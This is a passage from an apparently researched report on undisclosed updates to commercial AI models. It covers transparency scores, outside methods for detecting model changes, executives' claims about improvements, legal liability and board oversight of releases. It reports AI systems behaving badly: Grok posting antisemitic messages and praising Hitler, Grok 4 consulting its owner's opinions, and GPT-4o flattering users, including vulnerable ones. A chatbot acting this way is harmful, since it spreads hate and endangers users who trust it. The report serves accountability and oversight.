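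One researcher scored every company, using public documents and ordinary API access, and attached a source and a quotation to each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two scorers would have disagreed. When every company got zero on a question, the researchers searched current and archived documents for a counterexample.

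The average score was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, earned a slightly higher percentage of its possible points than OpenAI did, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
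| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents fixed snapshots that developers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders link the model it serves to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

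The table suggests that companies test their models and publish many of the results, but give outsiders no way to confirm which model they tested.

OpenAI documented GPT-5 at length, for example, but the system card does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. The card gives safety scores for systems called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. If an auditor gets a worse score than the card reports, she can't tell whether the model has deteriorated or she has tested a different version. She also can't tell which edition of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the system in the card, because the policies cover the whole service and not particular models.

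Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and developers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. An auditor must also trust that Anthropic serves the snapshot named in the API's response.

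### How a company could prove which model it serves

Replicate, one of the hosting services, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from the version's files that changes if any file changes. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the service is still running an identical version, and they treat this as evidence that the missing link is technically possible.

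However, a dishonest host could keep displaying the old hash on its web page while running something else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines a stronger method, which uses Nvidia chips that can run a model in a sealed area and let customers verify what is running there. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer more than the AI company. In a trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%.

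The cost seems manageable, but the company has to want to do it. It would also need to let outsiders inspect enough of the surrounding software to know what the chip had verified. Proof about the weights alone would not cover the system prompt, classifiers or router.

### What a low score does not prove

A low score on the Silent Updates Scorecard does not show that a company deceived anyone, skipped a test or changed its models more often than its rivals did. A company might test every update carefully and publish nothing, or publish a great deal about a dangerous chatbot. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, so the researchers could verify less about it. They consulted many of the documents in May 2026, so the scores do not reflect later improvements.

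Some of the marking was strict. A chatbot earned credit for naming its model only if the company gave the exact snapshot, so telling users that they were talking to "GPT-5" earned none. This standard is sensible for a regulator who wants to know whether the chatbot matches the API, but most users would find the family name more helpful than a snapshot identifier. The zero scores for linking a model to its evaluation are harder to dispute, because one company with a working method would have disproved them.

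### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can also look for updates by asking a model the same questions at different times. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They first reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing from 52% to 10%. The results spread quickly among users who already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse.

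Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the original test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so neither was good at telling primes from other numbers. The June version had also started adding formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the marks as errors. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, but the change still mattered because a program that ran GPT-4's code automatically could suddenly have stopped working, even if the code itself was good.

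OpenAI had openly offered the two versions of GPT-4 under different names, so this was not a silent update. To catch a silent update, someone has to keep testing a model whose name stays the same, which soon becomes expensive. The DailyBench project ran standard tests on five models four times a day for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

Asking a model to identify itself is easy but unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer, but correctly gave their size and level of compression less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make some of them identify themselves as a different company's model.

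An auditor gets better results by collecting large samples of ordinary answers before and after a suspected update and testing whether chance could explain the difference. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard statistical test for this and proposes that developers share the costs by running community observatories.

These text comparisons can miss small changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish full models' answers from those of quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A more sensitive test, which compared the overall distribution of answers, could detect the quantized copy of a large model if the copy answered every request. But when the copy answered only 20% of requests, the test reported a change about as often as it would for an unchanged model. The test could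 therefore easily miss an update that a company releases to a fifth of its users.

### Using token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Some APIs return these probabilities along with the chosen token. The probabilities give an auditor a much better signal than the text alone, because they can shift even when the answer stays the same.

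*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this principle. It sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests even without an update, so the detector averages them over several requests in each of two periods and measures the difference between the averages. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

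The researchers tested the detector on small open models they had altered, some by only a single step of further training. The table compares the detector with two older methods. The accuracy figure, AUC, is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly checks of one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

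| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing distributions of answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Tracking token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges for the algebra questions and the probability method overlap, so the probability method's clearest overall advantage is its lower price. It was also better at detecting very small changes.

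*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from the text of replies alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' APIs, returned token probabilities. The method looks for prompts to which two replies are almost equally likely, then lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token.

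Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" the same score, so each appears half the time. If an update raises the score of "yes" by 0.05, then at the ordinary temperature of 1 it appears about 51% of the time, a change that few auditors would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it appears more than 99% of the time, because at temperature T a lead of d makes "yes" e^(d/T) times as likely as "no". A prompt on which "yes" already leads by a wide margin would show no change at either temperature.

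The researchers sent very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those whose replies differed. They found at least one such prompt for about three quarters of the 131 commercial services they tried. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still raise many false alarms. One that checks a model every hour makes 8,760 checks a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. In their live trial, the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

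### What the detectors found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities on 189 services for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Without confirmation from the companies, it is unclear how many of the 37 were real updates. The researchers may also have missed some updates because they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

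They flagged no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they followed, which is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its API models stable. They did flag one change in GPT-4o when it was served through Microsoft's Azure.

The newer method, which uses only text, found eight lasting changes on 53 services in 23 days. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting service, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who read only the model's name, and not the changelog, would have missed the switch.

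These methods are useful for detecting changes, but they can't identify what changed or whether it made the model worse. An outsider who wants to know whether a chatbot has become more flattering still has to test it for flattery. Retraining can trigger a detection, but so can a new graphics chip. The methods may miss a classifier that blocks more questions about suicide, because it shouldn't affect the response to the letter "x". They work on APIs, where auditors control the settings, but are hard to apply to ChatGPT or Claude's app, where memory, routing and A/B tests interfere with the results.

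Reductions in reasoning are also hard to detect, since the company often hides the intermediate text. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit of reasoning effort that does not need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Such an audit might have helped the ChatGPT subscribers whose Extended setting OpenAI accidentally shortened, if they could have run it on the app.

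### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders with the right tools may still lack clear permission to use them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted, or might restrict, independent benchmarking. Cohere prohibited using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though it was among the most open companies on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which a company could stretch to cover benchmarking.

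The researchers count both kinds of clause as restrictions, but a ban on building a rival product does not obviously stop a university from measuring sycophancy. As evidence of the risk, they cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, after which the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns. But OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Researchers have also monitored hundreds of commercial services without any reported legal trouble. The greater danger may be that a cautious university lawyer reads the clause and tells a researcher not to begin a study.

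Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. The safe harbour would put little burden on honest companies, but it would not stop a company from making tests harder in other ways, such as removing token probabilities from its API. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheapest checks there, although its own API still allowed them. OpenAI may have made the change for a reason unrelated to testing.

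### Why companies keep quiet

Companies have some good reasons for not describing every change, and the strongest is security. If OpenAI announced exactly which jailbreak a new classifier blocks, attackers would know what to try against products that had not yet received the fix. But the company could immediately publish the date of the change and the kind of component involved, and give the details later. Attackers can already detect a change by testing the model, so complete silence mostly keeps the information from ordinary users.

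Competition is a weaker reason for secrecy. Companies understandably want to protect their training methods, and researchers have used even token probabilities to work out part of a private model's internal structure. This may justify limits on what an API returns, but it doesn't explain why a company can't tell customers that answers have become shorter or that an alias now points to a new snapshot, since a rival could discover both in an afternoon.

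Companies could put minor changes, such as punctuation edits to a system prompt, in a log that software can search, and send notices only about larger ones. This would address another possible objection from companies, that they make too many small changes for anyone to read about. The proposal for three triggers described earlier is one way to separate minor changes from larger ones. The log could also help the company's own staff trace faults.

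Other people rely on a chatbot staying the same, or at least on knowing when it changes. A developer whose product fails can waste days searching her own code for a fault that came from the model. A researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment, and a regulator may approve one version of a system while the public uses another. They need to know at least the name of the version, the date of the change and which component changed. A company can disclose all of this without revealing how it trains its models.

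Most chatbot users will never open a changelog or system card. A one-line notice in the chat would help them more, such as "ChatGPT now gives shorter answers to health questions", with a link to the test results.

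## Executives' public claims about improvements

A chief executive's post about an update can reach millions of users in a day. These posts are usually short and enthusiastic, and they leave out most of what the company's tests found. If the update then fails, journalists cite the post when they report on the failure.

### How a claim creates risk

Suppose a chief executive posts that her company's chatbot is now "much better at health questions". Most users might not have noticed a change without the post, but now thousands of them ask about their symptoms, and some are doctors looking for mistakes. A wrong drug dose that would have been an ordinary error before the post now contradicts a specific promise. People share screenshots of the answer beside her post, and reporters ask her, rather than the engineers who retrained the model, to explain it.

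The post is also a dated record that anyone can later compare with what staff knew that day. Lawyers for injured users can quote it in court. A California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

The attention can also help, because users who know about a change can report its faults sooner. OpenAI decided to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o only two days after Sam Altman praised it, even though public praise might make an update more embarrassing to withdraw.

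### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk accused Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, of "parroting legacy media" when it answered, accurately, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. In June 2025 he asked users of X, his social network, for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. PolitiFact's Madison Czopek, in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

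On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote on X, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and added that users "should notice a difference" when they asked it questions. Over the weekend, xAI added new instructions to Grok's published system prompt. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), one instruction was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

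At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the software that supplies Grok with instructions. The next day Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", and Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further, but it made some of its Nazi references without being goaded.

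That Tuesday, xAI stopped Grok's replies, removed the line about political incorrectness and began deleting posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The same day he launched its successor, Grok 4, which he had planned before the incident. He said it would be "maximally truth-seeking".

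Within two days, users found that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The published prompt did not tell it to. Willison, who reproduced the behaviour, thought the model had probably inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his opinions. By 15 July, xAI had changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis instead, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

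### xAI's explanation and the published prompts

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed Monday's code change, which it said had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. Staff had removed instructions and run other experiments to find the ones responsible. The three lines they identified, which Engadget quoted, differ from the ones xAI had added to the published prompt.

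| | Published prompt | Instructions xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
| When they took effect | Weekend of 5–6 July | About 11 p.m. on 7 July |
| Political correctness | Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Don't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct |
| Other instructions | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Reflect the tone and context of the post; reply like a human and be engaging |
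| What xAI did next | Removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July; later prompts included a similar one | Removed the obsolete code |

The timing supports xAI's account. Grok had been using the published lines for at least a day before the code change, and the posts that caused the outcry came after the change. An instruction to match the tone of a post would also explain why Grok echoed neo-Nazis.

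But this does not show that the published lines played no part. If the behaviour needed both sets of instructions, removing either would have stopped it, so an experiment could have implicated the obsolete lines even though the published ones had contributed. xAI did not say whether it had tested the two sets separately, and its removal of the published line on 8 July suggests that staff suspected that line at the time. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the company's explanation flimsy and traced the episode to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics. Those efforts may explain why xAI wrote such instructions, but the code change may still explain why Grok became so extreme that day.

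If xAI's account is right, the fault did not exist when Musk praised Grok three days earlier. But he did not say which version he meant or what had improved, so users had no reason to think the change he praised was different from the one that failed.

xAI described how it investigated the posts but not how it had tested the code change before release. It did not say whether anyone had reviewed the change, tried it on offensive posts or released it to a small group first. A few dozen hostile posts might have been enough to expose a chatbot that matched the tone of whatever it read. In May, xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Either the review missed the obsolete instructions in July, or it did not cover code that could bring them back. xAI had also published no system card for Grok 4 by 11 July, so outsiders could not find out which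 tests the new model had passed.

### Two statements by Sam Altman

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, Altman wrote that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The test results gave the claim some support, but he did not mention the Model Behavior team's objection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether he knew of the objection when he posted.

In his second statement, in mid-October 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so. That month, Nick Turley told staff in his "Code Orange" message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

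OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, about two weeks after Altman's post. It estimated how many people showed signs of distress in a given week and how much the latest update had reduced answers in real conversations that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, and some people belong in more than one row.

| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | People | Fall in substandard answers |
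|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

OpenAI also reported that 91% of answers in its difficult tests on suicide and self-harm met its standards, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5.

These results support the claim if "mitigate" means "reduce", but they don't show that OpenAI had solved the problem. If 20 in every 100 answers had fallen short before the update, a 65% reduction would still leave seven. OpenAI wrote the standards used to judge the answers, and it warned that its estimates of how many people were affected might change materially. The figures count bad answers, so they can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

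Altman said that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of mentally fragile users. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. This estimate is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07%, since someone can be prone to delusions without showing signs of psychosis in a particular week. A weekly count of crises therefore leaves out many people whom a flattering chatbot might harm later.

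Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, praised GPT-5's specific advice for conditions such as depression but said the model could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI responded to Vasan by saying it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations, and it reported more than 95% reliability in a difficult test of them. But it reported this result for self-harm and suicide, with a chart of conversations in which users asked for instructions, so the test does little to show whether ChatGPT would notice a delusion developing over several weeks. In May 2026 OpenAI still described recognising risks that emerge over time as "a difficult, long-term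 challenge".

A claim like Altman's, that OpenAI had "mitigated" the problem, can also go out of date when the company replaces a model. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more bad answers in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it replaced.

### When a claim breaks the law

Under US consumer law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal rule, presumes that claims about health and safety affect those choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

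Consumers can't sue under the federal rule, so they rely on state laws. California's main laws against unfair competition and false advertising require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is a problem for someone who used a chatbot for free. A separate California law bars large AI developers from making false statements about catastrophic risks.

Vague praise is usually legal. Lawyers call it puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer would treat as a statement of fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that a pizza chain's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery on its own but became misleading when used with advertisements that compared the chain's sauce and dough with a rival's. Similarly, "our smartest update yet" is probably puffery on its own, but might become a factual claim if it appears above a chart of test scores. A claim that an update "makes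 30% fewer errors on medical questions" is factual wherever it appears.

Securities fraud is harder to prove. Investors who sue must show that:

- a statement was false or misleading about something important to investors
- the speaker knew this or was reckless about it
- they bought or sold shares in reliance on the statement
- they lost money because of the falsehood

Suppose an investor buys a share for $100 after a company announces that an update has passed its safety tests. The company later admits that the update failed, and the share falls to $94. If the market fell 2% that day, the false claim could plausibly explain only about $4 of the $6 loss, and less if the company also announced poor sales.

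Investors who sue over an executive's public claim must prove more than that it was false. In 2018 Elon Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Investors also sued, and the judge ruled before the trial that the statement was false, but in 2023 a jury found Musk not liable.

### Apple's promises about Siri

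Apple advertised an update to its assistant, Siri, before the update was ready. It announced a more capable Siri in June 2024, and that September it promoted the new features in an advertisement starring the actor Bella Ramsey. In March 2025 it told customers that the features would arrive later than planned, and it removed the advertisement from YouTube. Customers sued that month, arguing that Apple had sold them phones with features that "did not exist or were materially misrepresented", according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025).

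The dispute was partly about Apple's advertising of Apple Intelligence, its group of AI features, as "available now". The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, found that this implied the new Siri would be ready when the phones went on sale. Apple replied that it had described a gradual release and that nearly two dozen other features were already available, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*. Both could be right, because an advertisement can be accurate about most features and still be misleading about the one it shows people using.

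In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over missing Siri features, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets a presumptive payment of $25 per phone and a maximum of $95. Some plaintiffs objected that the settlement ignored large differences in the value of buyers' claims. The judge disagreed because the missing features were worth the same on every phone.

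In November, lawyers expected claimants to get at least $61 per phone, about 8% of the $799 price of an iPhone 16. The final approval hearing is on 24 February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026), and Apple will not pay customers until several months later.

The settlement did not resolve a separate case brought by investors, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. South Korea's public pension fund, the National Pension Service, leads that case, and its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) names Apple's Tim Cook and Craig Federighi among the defendants. The investors have to show what the executives knew, which the customers generally did not have to do. Apple argues that the investors have no proof the company knew in June 2024 that Siri would be late, according to The Star's *Apple seeks dismissal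 of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026).

Apple also denies that fraud caused its share price to fall. The cause is especially hard to establish because the lawsuit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it had complied with a court order in a dispute with the games company Epic. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Both sides have finished their written arguments, according to *Apple Inc*, a page by the investors' law firm, Kessler Topaz. The page lists no decision.

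The Siri settlement is a limited guide to chatbot updates. No court decided whether Apple had broken the law, and the customers' complaint was unusually simple because they had paid for phones and could show that the features were missing. A ChatGPT user who paid nothing and got a more flattering chatbot would have a much harder case.

### How the statements compare

The table gives a rough assessment of the statements under these rules. OpenAI and xAI were private companies at the time, so investors would have found it harder to sue over their executives' statements than over Apple's.

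| Statement | Can someone check it? | Consumer deception | Securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Grok improved "significantly" | Hardly, since he gave no measure or version | Probably puffery | Weak case |
| Musk: Grok 4 will be "maximally truth-seeking" | Hardly | Probably puffery | Weak case |
| Altman: "improved both intelligence and personality" | Intelligence partly, personality hardly | Probably puffery, though he omitted the testers' doubts | Weak case, since tests gave him some support |
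| Altman: serious mental health issues mitigated | Partly | A health claim that needs evidence; OpenAI later published some | Weak case unless he knew it was misleading |
| OpenAI: 65–80% fewer substandard answers | Yes, with OpenAI's data | Deceptive if OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it | Possible only if it was false and investors relied on it |
| Apple: "available now" | Yes | Strong case, but Apple settled without admitting wrongdoing | Undecided |

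The law therefore gives executives a reason to be vague. OpenAI took more legal risk by publishing a percentage than Musk did by calling Grok "significantly" better, even though the percentage was more useful. Strict penalties for every wrong number would lead companies to stop publishing numbers. Regulators would do better to treat confident safety claims as statements of fact by default, and to go easier on companies that publish their results and correct mistakes promptly.

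### What changes when a company goes public

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Securities fraud law already covered its private share sales, but now that anyone can buy the shares on an exchange, many more people could sue if a false statement inflated the price. They would also find it easier to prove that they relied on the statement. Since 1988, US courts have generally presumed that investors in an efficient market rely on important public statements, because the share price reflects them. Investors can also use the public price to measure their losses.

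Anthropic must now publish quarterly and annual reports and describe the main risks to its business. It can also be liable for important errors, even unintentional ones, in the document it used to sell its shares. It has some legal protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for false statements about the present, so executives could more safely say that they expect Claude to improve than that it already has.

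In April 2026, Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. Its account of the Claude Code faults doesn't contradict this. But if it repeated that statement now and internal messages showed otherwise, both shareholders and customers could sue. Claude is central to Anthropic's business, so investors could plausibly argue that a serious fault in it mattered to them.

Going public could also make Anthropic say less. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, but only over omissions that make another statement misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a release note that mentions "various improvements" to one that describes them. Anthropic has been a public company for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell whether it will become more or less candid.

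xAI's position changed earlier. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, and by the end of the day investors valued it at more than $2 trillion, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Investors who bought SpaceX shares then could hardly claim that Musk's post of July 2025 had misled them. But when he praises Grok now, he does so as chief executive of a public company. His lawyers could argue that a single update to Grok is too small to matter to SpaceX's investors, an argument Anthropic would find harder to make about Claude.

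SpaceX described Grok more soberly to investors than Musk had on X. In its share offering documents, it warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks, including reputational damage and misinformation. It also warned that investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools could cause it to lose access to some markets, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Musk was franker about xAI on X than SpaceX was in its IPO filing. He posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had left this out of the filing and questioned whether it should reconsider the value of xAI's assets, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

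### Whether backlash changes anything

There is no good public evidence that the backlash against either failed update reduced usage. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million by autumn. It might have grown faster without the backlash, but nobody can tell from the totals. Turley warned in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, which suggests that OpenAI worried at least as much about making ChatGPT less friendly as about making it too flattering.

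The evidence on Grok is weaker. SpaceX disclosed that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features as of 31 March 2026, according to askhoma's copy of a WIRED article, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). Without a comparable figure from before July 2025, this figure shows only that many people still used Grok.

Backlash has had a clearer effect on how companies test and release updates than on what executives claim. After users complained about GPT-4o, OpenAI sped up work on sycophancy tests. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI removed the obsolete code and said it had reorganised the whole system. But Musk called Grok 4 "maximally truth-seeking" the day after the Hitler incident, which suggests that embarrassment alone doesn't make executives more careful about what they promise.

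### What a defensible announcement contains

A defensible announcement says what changed, how the company tested it, which faults it knows about and how users can go back. Altman's post about GPT-4o did none of this beyond naming the model. A better one might have read:

> We are updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT today. We trained it with newer data and more of your feedback. In a trial, users preferred it to the March version. Some of our expert testers found it too quick to flatter people, and we don't have a test for that yet. You can return to the March version in settings until 25 May.

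The option to return to the old version is invented, but OpenAI could have written the rest from what its staff knew. If managers had read the sentence about flattery in a draft before the release, they might have waited for a test.

This post would have been less exciting, and a lawyer might worry about admitting a fault, but it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a problem it described in the announcement. The warning has to be near the claim, because a footnote doesn't correct a misleading headline. Apple should have stated the exception for Siri in the same sentence as its claim that its AI features were "available now."

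Someone who knows the test results should also check the post before the executive publishes it. Musk's 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission required Tesla to approve in advance any of his posts that contained important information about the company. An AI company could apply the same rule to claims about safety and give the final check to the person who ran the tests.

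## Board oversight of releases

If an AI company's chief executive approves an update over employees' objections, only the board of directors can overrule that decision. Most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they can't try every new version of a chatbot. They have to decide which ones they need to hear about.

The public record of board oversight of releases is fullest for OpenAI, mainly because its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and several of the people involved later testified in court about the dismissal.

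### What directors can do

A board can oversee releases with the least effort by setting policy. For example, it could require a named executive to explain in writing why the company should release an update that does worse than the previous version on a self-harm test. Staff can apply that rule to every update, and directors need to read only the explanations.

Directors can also demand briefings on test results, incidents and disagreements among staff. They mostly hear what managers choose to tell them, although outside auditors who report directly to the board can make them less reliant on managers. They may also hear it late. If a board meets every 13 weeks and directors hear nothing between meetings, they will learn of a bad update six or seven weeks after release on average. By comparison, OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after four days.

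A board can delay a launch or give a committee the power to do so. This power helps only if directors know about the launch beforehand, and it works best when they can say what they are waiting for, such as a missing test.

Finally, directors can dismiss the chief executive. The threat gives their questions some force, but carrying it out disrupts the whole company and doesn't by itself fix an update.

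### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

Before OpenAI's directors had a safety committee, the company shared a panel called the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. The panel reviewed AI systems before release and was not a board of directors.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had cleared it. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also described the test in testimony in 2026. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

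The India test was a limited trial, much like an A/B test. A review held only before the full launch comes too late to protect the people in the trial. The episode also exposed a weakness of shared review panels, since one partner could go ahead without the panel's approval.

A later dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

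Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, made the broader allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati and Molo were probably describing the same episode, but her testimony about what Altman told her does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped a review.

A written rule that every new snapshot gets at least a short review would have left OpenAI's executives less to argue about.

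### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later gave an example on a podcast. She said nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022 and it learned of the release on Twitter, according to Silicon UK. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an existing family of models and released it as a research preview, so managers may have thought it too minor to mention, though it soon became the company's main product.

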